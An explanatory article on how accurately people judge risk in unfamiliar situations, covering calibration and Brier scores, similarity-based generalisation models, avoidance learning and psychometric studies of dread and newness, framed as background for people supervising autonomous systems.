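# How reliably people judge risk in unfamiliar situations, and what that means for overseeing autonomous systems

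## What a risk judgement is and how its accuracy can be checked

A risk judgement is an estimate of how likely something is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. People often have to make one about things they have never encountered. For example, a walker who finds an unfamiliar kind of snake on the path has to decide whether to step past it or turn back. She may rely on what she knows about other snakes, on her alarm at how strange this one looks, or on the fact that a friend walks here every week and has never been harmed. People commonly judge risk in these ways, and psychologists have measured how accurate several of them are. This now matters to people who oversee autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person deciding each one. Someone supervising a driverless car or a software agent may have only seconds to decide whether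 it is about to do damage, in conditions new to both the supervisor and the system.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses the grass snake to distinguish uncertainty from risk, which people easily confuse. Someone who meets a grass snake on a path and does not know whether the species is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning because it has no poison. Her alarm can be sensible given what she knows, even though her judgement of the risk is wrong.

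The same entry lists five common senses of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. Here, risk means the probability of a harmful outcome together with its severity. The two are kept separate because multiplying them loses something people care about. A one-in-a-hundred chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths, but few people would treat them as the same danger. In *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough* (Scientific American, 2019), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls asking the public to estimate yearly deaths from various causes. Strong opponents of nuclear power gave it a very low yearly toll, which puzzled the researchers until they asked what "risk" meant to these people and learned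 that they were thinking about a very bad year.

### Where the probability comes from

Writers on uncertainty still use a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He described three situations in which people judge probabilities. Anyone can work out the chance of a six on a fair die by reasoning alone. An insurer finds the chance of a fire by counting how many similar buildings burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases to count. Knight called measurable chances "risk" and the manufacturer's position "uncertainty". Many people now call the latter Knightian or deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows the probabilities and perhaps nobody can even list the possible outcomes.

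The insurer's similar buildings are a reference class, meaning the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable and uses to estimate how often harm occurs. Choosing the class is hard. Knight pointed out that nothing is absolutely unique, so a person can always form a class by being loose enough about what counts as similar. The walker could count all snakes, all snakes in this country, or all brown snakes with a yellow collar. Each class has its own frequency of dangerous bites, and she cannot determine from the snake alone which one to use.

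Deep uncertainty is a matter of degree. Strictly speaking, according to the Stanford entry, probabilities are known only in textbook cases such as dice and coins assumed to be fair. Everywhere else, treating a probability as known is a simplification, which is reasonable for a machine part with a long record of use but much less reasonable for a new type of part.

People still arrive at a figure despite these difficulties. Knight's manufacturer makes his best estimate, then judges how far he can trust it. Both judgements can be wrong, and the second affects what he does next as much as the first does.

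### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

A situation is unfamiliar when the person judging it has little or no relevant experience of it. Sometimes it is new only to that person. The walker's snake, for example, is in field guides, so she can look it up or ask someone.

Sometimes a situation is new to everyone, and there is no existing guide to consult. Fischhoff's example in Scientific American was the self-driving car in 2019. Engineers understood the physics of its laser sensors well but not how the sensors performed in snow and gloom, and hardly anyone had studied how pedestrians behave around such cars.

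A situation can also change without looking different. A skater crosses a pond that she crossed safely all last week, but since yesterday a current has thinned the ice from below. A driver gets into a car whose driver-assistance software updated itself overnight. Both have plenty of experience, but only with the ice and the software as they were before the change.

Unnoticed change is the worst of these for the person judging the risk, because it gives no warning. A strange snake prompts some caution because it looks strange, but the skater's pond looks the same as it always has. Knight observed that people judge the future by the past, assuming that the same things behave the same way in the same circumstances. They can check whether things are the same only against what they observe. If the change lies in something they don't observe, the present case looks like every case they remember,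 and the old reference class still seems to fit. The skater's safe crossings even make her more confident, and she doesn't discover her mistake until the ice gives way or somebody drills a hole and measures the ice.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, use a jar of marbles to explain accuracy and overconfidence. If the jar holds 250 marbles, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. A guesser may also give a range and say that such ranges contain the true number 90% of the time. If they contain it less often, the guesser is overconfident.

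Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and results. Of the events that a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Overconfidence is stating more certainty than the results justify. Checking for either takes more than one judgement, because an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, and that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

Calibration is also not enough by itself. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A good measure should reward telling the wet days from the dry ones as well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for the United States Weather Bureau, and it is still among the most widely used. In its common form, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast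 and outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

Here n is the number of cases, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.) In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts score 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Statisticians call the score "proper" because, on average, a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. Brier's paper also compares 85 rain forecasts with the results. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so the forecaster was plainly overconfident.

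The score can also be applied to accidents. Two people watch ten operations of a new machine. The first gives every operation a 10% chance of an accident, and the second gives each 1%. One accident happens. For the first person, the nine operations without an accident contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the accident contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 0.90 and an average of 0.090. For the second, the nine contribute 0.0001 each and the accident contributes 0.9801, for an average of 0.098.

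| Steady forecast | Score with no accident in ten cases | Score with one accident in ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.098 |

The two people disagree tenfold about the danger, but their scores differ by only 0.008. One accident more or less changes the first person's score by 0.08, ten times that difference. Luck can also reverse their ranking. If the true chance is 10%, ten operations will still pass without an accident about 35% of the time, giving the person who said 1% the better score. This is one reason a short accident-free record is weak evidence that the risk is low.

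More data helps only slowly, and even 10,000 cases may not show which of two forecasts of a rare event is better. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared a forecast of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 3,000 over that many cases. The higher forecast implies ten events and the lower about three. To allow for chance, their test favours the higher forecast only if there are more than 12 events and the lower only if there are fewer than two. The test favours neither forecast 79% of the time if the higher one is exactly right, and 85% of the time if the lower one is.

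The Brier score also penalises forecasts of "impossible" too lightly when events are rare. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) takes an event with a true chance of 10% and shows that a forecast of zero gets a better score on average than a forecast of 25%, even though it rules the event out. Jewson would replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of zero then gets the worst possible score as soon as the event occurs. The likelihood score seems the better choice where lives depend on the answer, but it can't make up for a lack of data. In the example of the machine, one accident in ten is about four times as probable under the 10% forecast as under the 1% forecast, which only weakly favours the 10% forecast. In the earthquake calculation, switching to a logarithmic score of this kind raises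 the chance of correctly picking the higher forecast from 21% to 30%.

### When there are too few outcomes to score

The accuracy of a risk judgement is even harder to check when the harm is rare. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) states a general limit that data cannot distinguish two models if they differ only about an event so improbable that the number of cases times its probability is still small. There are no cases for checking a judgement about a harm that has never occurred in a system that has never run.

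Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards whoever predicts disaster every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that arguably the only remedy is to score all the available cases, including those where nothing happened. A very small probability can also be unreliable, even when it comes from a careful analysis, because the analysis may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) discusses a report that puts a disaster at one in a billion, and revises the figure to one in a million to allow for errors in the theory, the model or the calculation. For example, if the analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, and the disaster would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance, the possible mistake alone contributes one in a million, which is a thousand times the original figure.

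Researchers therefore test risk judgement on questions they can score. In one kind of test, people estimate how many die each year from causes such as drowning, homicide or stroke, and researchers compare the answers with official counts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe the pioneering 1978 study, in which estimates rose with the true frequencies but were poor overall. Such tests measure the size and direction of people's errors about real dangers. But these dangers are familiar and have published statistics, so the tests provide little direct evidence of how well people judge a danger that has no statistics.

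In laboratory gambles the experimenter sets the odds, so the error in a participant's judgement can be calculated exactly. The experimenter can also hide the odds or reveal them a little at a time. This is the cleanest way to study how people learn from a run of outcomes, but it is also the least realistic, because participants know that the possible outcomes are fixed, usually know what they are, and never have to think of ways things could go wrong. General-knowledge quizzes have a similar limit. *Risk Intelligence* (Evans, 2012) reports calibration tests in which over 6,000 people gave probabilities that statements with known answers were true. Such a quiz measures whether the statements someone rates as 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Whether this skill carries over to questions without known answers is disputed, and Rae and Alexander note that specialists were still arguing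 about a version of this problem 25 years after it first came up.

Forecasts scored later come closer to the real task, since nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects and others "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes by 2025. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk a person predicted. The scores are therefore evidence of skill on short-run questions, but they gave almost no help in deciding whose view of catastrophe to believe. A simple rule that nothing would change also did well, partly because many of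 the questions asked about improbable events that did not happen, but such a rule would fail to predict a catastrophe.

The last substitute, checking whether judges agree, needs no outcomes. Wide disagreement is evidence of error, because very different probabilities for the same event cannot all be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because judges can share a mistake. Wright and colleagues make a related point about a single judge, whose probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, just as a metre rule that is really 99 cm long gives consistent but wrong measurements.

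Some researchers have nonetheless built scoring systems on agreement. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews "reciprocal scoring", which scores forecasters by how close their forecasts are to those of another group. In a study where the outcomes could be checked, it produced forecasts nearly as accurate as ordinary scoring did. A second study applied it to a question whose outcome nobody could observe, so it could only demonstrate the procedure, not check the forecasts' accuracy.

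In a related exercise, the 2022 tournament asked participants to predict each other's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the people who predicted others best plausibly understood the opposing arguments best. Another possible explanation is that people whose own views are near the middle of the group can predict it well just by assuming that everyone else agrees with them, which would produce the same pattern whether or not the middle is right.

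### Whether risk is something an estimate can miss

These tests all assume that there is something to be right or wrong about, which not everyone accepts. On the realist view, as Rae and Alexander describe it, risk is an objective quantity, so some estimates are closer than others even though we may never learn the true value. On the constructivist view, nobody can separate the risk itself from people's experience and ideas of it. A risk assessment is then a cultural product that records how a group reached a decision, and checking it means asking whether the group can justify its choices. Few researchers hold either view in its pure form.

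The constructivists have a strong case on severity. No measurement can settle whether one accident that kills a hundred people is worse than a hundred accidents that kill one each, or how bad an injury is compared with a death. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, treats who should define and evaluate risk, and by what rules, as ethical questions. Values also affect how much evidence people demand before they act. The Stanford entry gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Grounding a sound aircraft is a much smaller mistake than flying a defective one, so it makes sense to act on a suspicion that falls short of scientific proof.

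The case is weaker on probability. A grass snake is not venomous, whatever a culture believes about snakes. But as Knight saw, someone who knew everything about how a die was made and thrown would be certain of the result, so it is not obvious what the "true" probability of one particular accident would be. The tests do not need a true probability, because calibration compares people's estimates with what happened. Evans points out that this works even if probabilities are only degrees of belief.

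Rae and Alexander propose judging a risk estimate by what its maker claims for it. Someone who uses an estimate to decide whether a plant or a vehicle needs more protection is claiming that it describes the world accurately, while someone who only wants to explain how a committee reached its decision is not. The evidence on accuracy below concerns risk in this realist sense, meaning probability and harms that people can count. How dangerous something feels is a separate measure, and a mismatch between that feeling and the death toll is an error only if the person was trying to estimate deaths.

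## How people estimate a new risk from similar cases

People can judge an unfamiliar danger by comparing it with dangers they know. Suppose a swimmer sees a kind of jellyfish she has never seen before. She notices some of its features, perhaps its colour and the length of its tentacles, and remembers other jellyfish that shared them. The more a remembered jellyfish resembles this one, the more it counts towards her estimate of how likely this one is to sting.

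The swimmer uses a reference class more loosely than an insurer, who counts each building as either in the class or outside it. She lets every jellyfish she remembers count to some degree.

### How much each remembered case counts

Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed a law for this weighting. He placed things on a kind of map, which he called a psychological space, where things that people treat as alike lie close together. The chance that someone carries a learned response over from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them on the map:

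weight = e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance and λ sets how fast the weight falls. If λ is 1, a remembered case one step away has a weight of 0.37, a case two steps away 0.14, and a case three steps away 0.05. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* applies the same formula to learned fear and gives each person a separate λ, since some people generalise much more broadly than others.

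Shepard also had an argument for why the weight should fall this way. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, restate it with a newly encountered plant that may be edible or poisonous. Someone who finds that one plant is poisonous can conclude that it belongs to a poisonous kind, which covers some region of the map. She doesn't know how wide the region is or where in it her plant lies. If the region is ten steps wide, another plant two steps away has an 80% chance of lying inside it too. If the region is four steps wide the chance is 50%, and if it is two steps wide or less the chance is zero. She has to average over all the possible widths. Along a single dimension, the average is

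∫ (1 − d/s) p(s) ds, taken over all widths s greater than d

where p(s) is the probability density of width s, given that the region contains the known plant. For almost any reasonable beliefs about the widths, the answer is close to an exponential curve. For the beliefs that assume the least, it is exactly e^(−λd).

Shepard's evidence came from simple things such as shapes, colours and Morse code signals. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on 360 photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with more than 600,000 judgements. Some people rated how similar two pictures were. Others read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too. An exponential curve fitted both sets of answers better than a straight line did.

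For the enzyme question, though, the curve fit only slightly better than the straight line, explaining 52% of the variation for animals compared with 50%. For vegetables, where the ratings were very noisy, the figures were 20% and 18%. The study is good evidence that people generalise less as distance grows, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the decline. Because the questions had no right answers, it could not measure how accurately people generalise.

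### An example with two known hazards

Suppose that pink jellyfish have stung the swimmer on 80% of the occasions when she touched one, and clear jellyfish on 10%. The new jellyfish is one step from the pink kind on her mental map and two steps from the clear kind. With λ at 1, the weights are 0.368 and 0.135. A simple way to combine the two cases is a weighted average:

(0.368 × 80% + 0.135 × 10%) / (0.368 + 0.135) = 61%

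A person who generalises more narrowly, with λ at 2, would give more weight to the pink kind and estimate 72%. The choice of features matters more. If the swimmer had compared tentacles instead of colour, the new jellyfish might have been one step from the clear kind and two from the pink, and her estimate would have been 29%. She cannot use the formula to decide which comparison is right, because its inputs are distances she has already judged.

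Another weakness of the weighted average is that it doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the new jellyfish looks very little like either kind and lies five steps from the pink and six from the clear. Both weights are now below 0.01, but their ratio hasn't changed, so the answer is still 61%, even though she should be far less certain of it than before.

### An estimate that includes its own uncertainty

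Gaussian process regression is a statistical method that estimates unknown values from known ones nearby and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. Psychologists also use it as a model of how people generalise. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* describes it as uniting two older accounts, one in which people learn a rule and another in which they compare new cases with remembered examples.

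Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, used a version in which the link between two cases is k = e^(−d²/L). A larger L means that cases far apart still resemble each other. With one known case, measured without error, the method starts from the overall average and moves a fraction k of the way towards the known result. If total ignorance has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(1 − k²). With L at 1, this gives:

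| Distance from the known case | Share of the known result carried over | Remaining uncertainty (1 = total ignorance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A known case two steps away from the new one is almost useless for estimating the new risk, and the method reflects this. When there are several known cases, the method also accounts for near-duplicates repeating much of the same evidence.

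A cautious person can use the uncertainty in an estimate to decide whether an option is safe. Schulz and colleagues describe a rule that treats an option as safe only if its lower limit, the estimated payoff minus three standard deviations, is above the danger line. If the danger line is 5 and the estimated payoff is 7, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a lower limit of 5.5, so the option counts as safe. A standard deviation of 1 lowers the limit to 4, and the option no longer qualifies.

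### How closely people match the model

Schulz and colleagues tested this with a game. In the first experiment, 61 people looked for high payoffs among 21 positions along a line, where neighbouring positions tended to pay similar amounts. They saw one safe position at the start and then made up to ten choices. Any payoff below a red line ended the round early. Between 55% and 80% of the positions had payoffs below the red line, depending on the group.

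People scored better than chance and survived longer than they would have by choosing at random, but they stayed close to positions they had already tried. The model did not clearly predict their choices better than a simpler one in which people learn about each position separately, without generalising. Both models predicted choices best when combined with the rule "choose whatever is most likely to be above the line", and with that rule they did about equally well. Averaged over four choice rules, the simpler model did better. A typical participant's choices implied an L of 4.43, when the true value was 1, so people apparently treated distant positions as more alike than they were. Those who generalised most broadly also tended to score lower.

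In the second experiment, 62 people each played five rounds with a danger line and five without, on a grid of 121 squares. This time the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the simpler model in both kinds of round, perhaps because there were too many squares to learn about one at a time. People generalised about equally broadly with or without danger, but when there was danger, the rule of staying above the line fitted their choices best.

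Participants were also more cautious than the model predicted. Simulated players using each participant's fitted settings explored more, lost points early and slightly overtook the real players by about the ninth choice. The real players reached the end of a round more often. The model therefore describes fairly well how people estimate an untried option when there are many options, but people are less willing to act on that estimate than it predicts.

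### How far learned threat spreads

In the grid game, people could see exactly how far apart two squares were, but with real hazards they often can't be sure whether they are looking at the dangerous thing or something that looks like it. *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* (Norbury, Robbins and Seymour, 2018) examines how people act under this uncertainty. Participants saw flower-like shapes, some of which often brought a painful electric shock (for 26 people in a laboratory) or the loss of 10 cents (for 482 people online). Pressing an escape button always prevented the harm, but every five presses brought one extra shock or the loss of another 10 cents.

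A few of the shapes were harmless but looked like the dangerous ones. For the laboratory group, the researchers adjusted these lookalikes so that each person could tell the two kinds apart 75% of the time. The laboratory group escaped from the lookalikes 22% of the time and the online group 63%. At those rates, 100 lookalikes would result in about four extra shocks for a laboratory participant and cost an online participant about $1.26. The online group may have escaped more often because they paid less attention or saw the shapes less clearly on their own screens.

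Confusion between the shapes could explain the 22% without any generalisation, since people who mistake the lookalike for the dangerous shape a quarter of the time would escape about that often anyway. Models fitted to the whole sequence of choices give better evidence. In both groups, the best model combined confusion between shapes with a separate tendency to carry learned values over to similar shapes. Experience of harm spread much further than experience of safety, with fitted widths of 0.75 for harm and 0.03 for safety in the laboratory, and 0.70 and 0.06 online.

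Some of this caution makes sense. Pressing was a fifth as bad as a shock, so it was worthwhile whenever the chance of a shock was above 20%, and someone unsure which shape she was looking at could easily put the chance higher than that. But a person who always escapes never finds out that the lookalike is harmless. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models the same problem in animals that meet a new object. The most pessimistic simulated animals never stay near the object long enough to learn that it is safe.

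Some people can come to avoid much more than the situation that harmed them. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* gives the example of someone with post-traumatic stress disorder who avoids the junction where a car crash happened and then stops driving altogether. In the online group, Norbury and colleagues found that people with higher anxiety scores expected harm from a wider range of similar cases, although the link was weak.

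People also extend a learned threat to other members of a category, even when the members look quite different. Kesim, Pittig and Wong (2024), in *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, taught people that pictures of certain mammals brought a loud blast of noise and that pictures of birds did not. One group learned this from typical mammals (a bear, a cow and a gorilla) and the other from unusual ones (a bat, a platypus and a seal). Both groups then saw new mammals and birds and chose how much protection to take. Someone who chose 60% protection cut the chance of noise by 60% but gave up 60% of a small imaginary payment.

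People trained on bats, platypuses and seals distinguished more sharply between new mammals and new birds than people trained on typical mammals did. The researchers had expected people to generalise more broadly from typical mammals, as they had in earlier work on fear. The result may have arisen because bats, platypuses and seals have little in common except being mammals, or because the people trained on them were tested on typical mammals, which are easy to recognise as mammals. The design can't separate these explanations. None of the new animals was followed by noise, so people gained nothing from the payment they gave up, though they may have given it up more readily because the money was imaginary.

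How soon people expect to use a lesson may also affect how broadly they generalise it. *When time matters* cites a study by Ram and colleagues in which people generalised more broadly when they expected to use what they had learned in the distant future rather than soon, although they had learned it equally well and took the test at the same time in both cases.

### Inferring the danger from the reward

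People who remember no similar case may still know what is at stake. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, proposed that people then infer the unknown probability from the size of the payoff, using a risk-reward heuristic. For example, someone offered a large prize for a small stake assumes that winning is unlikely.

The arithmetic of a fair bet shows why this can work. If a person stands to gain G or lose L, and the bet favours neither side, the probability of winning is

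p = L / (L + G)

Pleskac and Hertwig found that large payoffs went with low probabilities in settings as different as roulette, life insurance, scientific publishing and the artificial insemination of cattle. In a fair bet, a $2 stake for a net gain of $2 has a 50% chance of winning, and the same stake for a net gain of $98 has a 2% chance. People can use the same link to judge danger, for example by suspecting that a job has something wrong with it if it pays three times the usual wage for similar work.

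Inferring a risk from the reward for taking it is sound when something ties rewards to risks. In a betting market, for example, anyone who offers odds that are too generous loses money and has to change them. The inference fails when the payoff was set without regard to the probability, or by someone who wants to mislead, as in a fraud that promises high returns at no risk. It also fails when the harm falls on people outside the bargain, since their losses need not affect the price. It may not help with dangers that are new to everyone, because a wage, for example, can include compensation only for hazards that the employer or the workers know about.

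### Where the comparison goes wrong

Similarity is useful only if the features a person compares are correlated with the cause of the harm. The death cap, a deadly mushroom, looks much like the edible paddy straw mushroom. People who learned to gather the edible kind in Asia have died after moving to places where the death cap grows. They were sensible to rely on their experience, since the mushroom looked like hundreds they had eaten, but they couldn't see the poison that made it different.

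People use more than appearance to judge whether two things share a hidden property. In the photograph study, Marjieh and colleagues found that ratings of similarity and ratings of whether two things shared an enzyme correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise in the answers partly explains why these correlations are below 1, but people may also consider different features when they judge a hidden property than when they judge similarity. How well they choose those features depends on what they know about causes, and in an unfamiliar situation they may know very little.

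The mushroom gatherers also had the wrong reference class. Their record of safe meals was accurate, but it came from places where this lookalike was not a danger. More such meals would have made them more confident without making the next one any safer. People can find this mistake by asking how the old cases were collected, but they will usually miss it if they ask instead how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

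People make a different error when a danger is growing. The cases most like next week are usually the last two weeks, so people often assume that the latest change will repeat. That works for steady growth but greatly underestimates exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period. Suppose an infection causes 100 cases in the first week, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Someone who expects another 200 cases to be added to the weekly count each week will predict 1,800 in the tenth week. If cases keep doubling, there will be 51,200. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to extend exponential series by intuition and found that their estimates fell far short of the true values.

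The error is easy to miss at first because the straight line is only slightly wrong over a short period. In the example, it predicts 600 cases for the fourth week, while doubling gives 800. Someone who has just learned about exponential growth may also extend the curve too far, since an infection eventually runs out of people to infect and can't keep doubling.

### When the shortcuts work

Researchers who study "ecological rationality", an approach associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, object to calling these shortcuts errors. They argue that a way of judging is good or bad only relative to the setting where people use it. Matching by appearance works where things that look alike usually behave alike, and inferring risk from reward works where a market or something similar links the two. A straight line is a good forecast of anything that changes steadily. When there is little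 data, simple rules can predict better than complicated ones, because a complicated rule can more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

Shepard's argument has the same form. The exponential law is right for a world where edible and poisonous things come in kinds, and each kind occupies a connected region of the map. Animals and people have long lived in such a world. But the law may not hold for things that aren't grouped this way, such as machines that look identical but run different software.

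The objection convincingly explains why people have these habits, and it corrects a bias in the research, since an experimenter can always build a task in which a useful habit fails. It is less help to someone deciding whether a new danger is like the old ones. She can rely on the shortcut if the new setting keeps the structure of the old one, but she often doesn't know whether it does. The skater on the thinned ice, for example, would put the distance between today's pond and last week's at zero. She would therefore give her safe crossings full weight, and a Gaussian process model would put her uncertainty at its lowest.

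## How newness and dread change the sense of danger

An unfamiliar thing can alarm people before they have compared it with anything. A walker who recoils from a strange snake may be reacting to its newness or to the dread of a fatal bite. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to measure how much newness and dread each add to the sense of danger. They have found that dread adds a good deal, while newness has a weaker and much less consistent effect.

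### How psychologists measure the qualities of a hazard

Researchers who study how people perceive risk mainly use the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards for riskiness and for other qualities. Fischhoff and colleagues began this work in 1978 by having people rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. The newness scale ran from 1 for a new risk to 7 for an old one, and the dread scale ran from 1 for a risk people can think about fairly calmly to 7 for one they dread at a gut level. Fischhoff's team averaged the ratings for each hazard and looked for scales that rose and fell together.

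*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans. Participants' ratings of how well scientists understand a risk and how well the people exposed to it do correlated at 0.85, so the two scales give much the same information. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying factors, in this case two. A scale's "loading" on a factor works like a correlation between them. Dread, for example, had a loading of 0.90 on one factor and −0.20 on the other. The squares of these numbers add up to 0.85, so the two factors account for 85% of the variation in the dread ratings. Across all nine scales, they account for 84%.

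The calculation finds only which scales are correlated, and researchers then name the factors. The usual names come from research on 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, which Paul Slovic summarised in *Perception of Risk* (1987). "Dread risk" combines lack of control, dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards judged to be unobservable, new, delayed in their effects, and unknown to science or to the people exposed.

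A hazard can be high on one factor and low on the other. Microwave ovens scored high on unknown risk in Slovic's data, but people did not dread them. Genetic engineering, listed as "DNA technology", scored high on both.

Slovic also compared how different groups ranked the original 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while a group of risk assessment experts ranked it twentieth.

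| Activity or technology | League members' rank | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 17 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |

Radiation alone doesn't explain why the League members ranked nuclear power first, because X-rays also involve radiation and ranked lower. The members saw X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar and less likely to kill than nuclear power, which they rated at or near the worst end of nearly every scale. College students also ranked nuclear power first, but members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth.

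### Dread predicts perceived risk better than newness does

Nuclear power was both new and dreaded, so separating the effects of the two qualities requires looking at the full set of hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber report that in the 1978 data, dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.64 and newness at 0.05. Squaring these correlations shows that, taken separately, dread accounts for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk and newness for less than 1%. Slovic also found, with the larger set of hazards, that dread mattered more than unknown risk. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

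Fox-Glassman and Weber collected their ratings in 2013, when many of the 30 items had become safer and all of them were 35 years older. The order from least to most risky had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. Nuclear power had dropped to tenth on unknown risk, yet people still ranked it second for danger, behind handguns. The result for unknown risk was more surprising. People had rated the least risky item 10 and the others relative to it, and the best fit for the averages was

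perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.5 × (unknown risk) + 4.4 × (dread risk)

According to this equation, when people dread two hazards equally, the less well known one seems less dangerous to them. The items at the top of the ranking help explain this. They included handguns, smoking, fire fighting and police work, which people know can kill because they have killed so many. The equation may therefore reflect how well documented the deaths are, and it is weak evidence that ignorance makes people feel safe.

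The list of 30 is also a poor test of newness, because almost everything on it is old. Even nuclear power, rated the newest item, had an average newness rating of 3.73, close to the middle of the scale. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) had 1,506 people rate the riskiness of a much broader set of 1,004 things, from vaccination to artificial intelligence, and another 2,360 people rate the nine qualities. Again, a factor made up largely of dread and fatal consequences predicted perceived risk well, with a correlation of 0.82. But newness and lack of knowledge did not form a clear separate factor. They were related to the dread factor at least as closely as to the second factor, which explained little more of the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth. Across a wide range of hazards, then, people tend to dread the newer and less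 known ones more, and the clear separation between newness and dread in the early studies may partly reflect which items the researchers chose.

Other recent work gives the two factors mixed support. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 activities, nine of them related to newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. Both factors appeared in the averaged ratings, but individuals' answers supported them only modestly. Individuals also tended to see less risk in activities they thought more beneficial. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied the nine scales to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. The scales for dread, catastrophe and death grouped together for every topic, as did the two about missing knowledge. But for half of the topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed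 a third factor. The measures of dread have therefore held up better than the two-factor map as a whole.

### Whether unfamiliar things simply seem more dangerous

Newness may raise perceived risk more than the weak link between them suggests, because newer hazards tend to have other qualities that lower it. Fox-Glassman and Weber tried to separate these effects by estimating the effect of each of nine qualities while holding the other eight constant. In that analysis, a hazard one point newer on the seven-point scale was judged 14.4 points riskier, while a hazard one point less known to the people exposed was judged 17.3 points less risky. Both estimates are fragile because the study covered only 30 hazards, and the newer ones were nearly always less known to the people exposed (the correlation was 0.86). A few unusual hazards could change both figures a great deal, so the analysis is not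 strong evidence that newness frightens people.

Studies of personal experience avoid this problem, because the same activity is familiar to one person and unfamiliar to another. In *Estimating everyday risk*, Keage and Loetscher (2018) asked 284 people to mark the risk of dying from each of 20 activities on a line from "very low" to "very high", and compared the marks with actual death rates. People generally rated deadlier activities as riskier, but they also gave higher ratings to activities they had never done, even after the researchers adjusted for the real danger. Inexperience may have made these activities seem more dangerous, but people who think skydiving is dangerous are also less likely to try it, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

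Experience may also change which qualities of a risk people attend to. *Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers* (2022) compared developers who had and hadn't met a particular kind of risk in their work. Among those who had occasionally met it, only dread was clearly linked to how severe they thought its impact would be. Among those who had never met it, unknown risk had a stronger link than dread. This suggests that averages over many people can hide an effect of unfamiliarity on beginners, though the experienced developers may have differed in other ways too.

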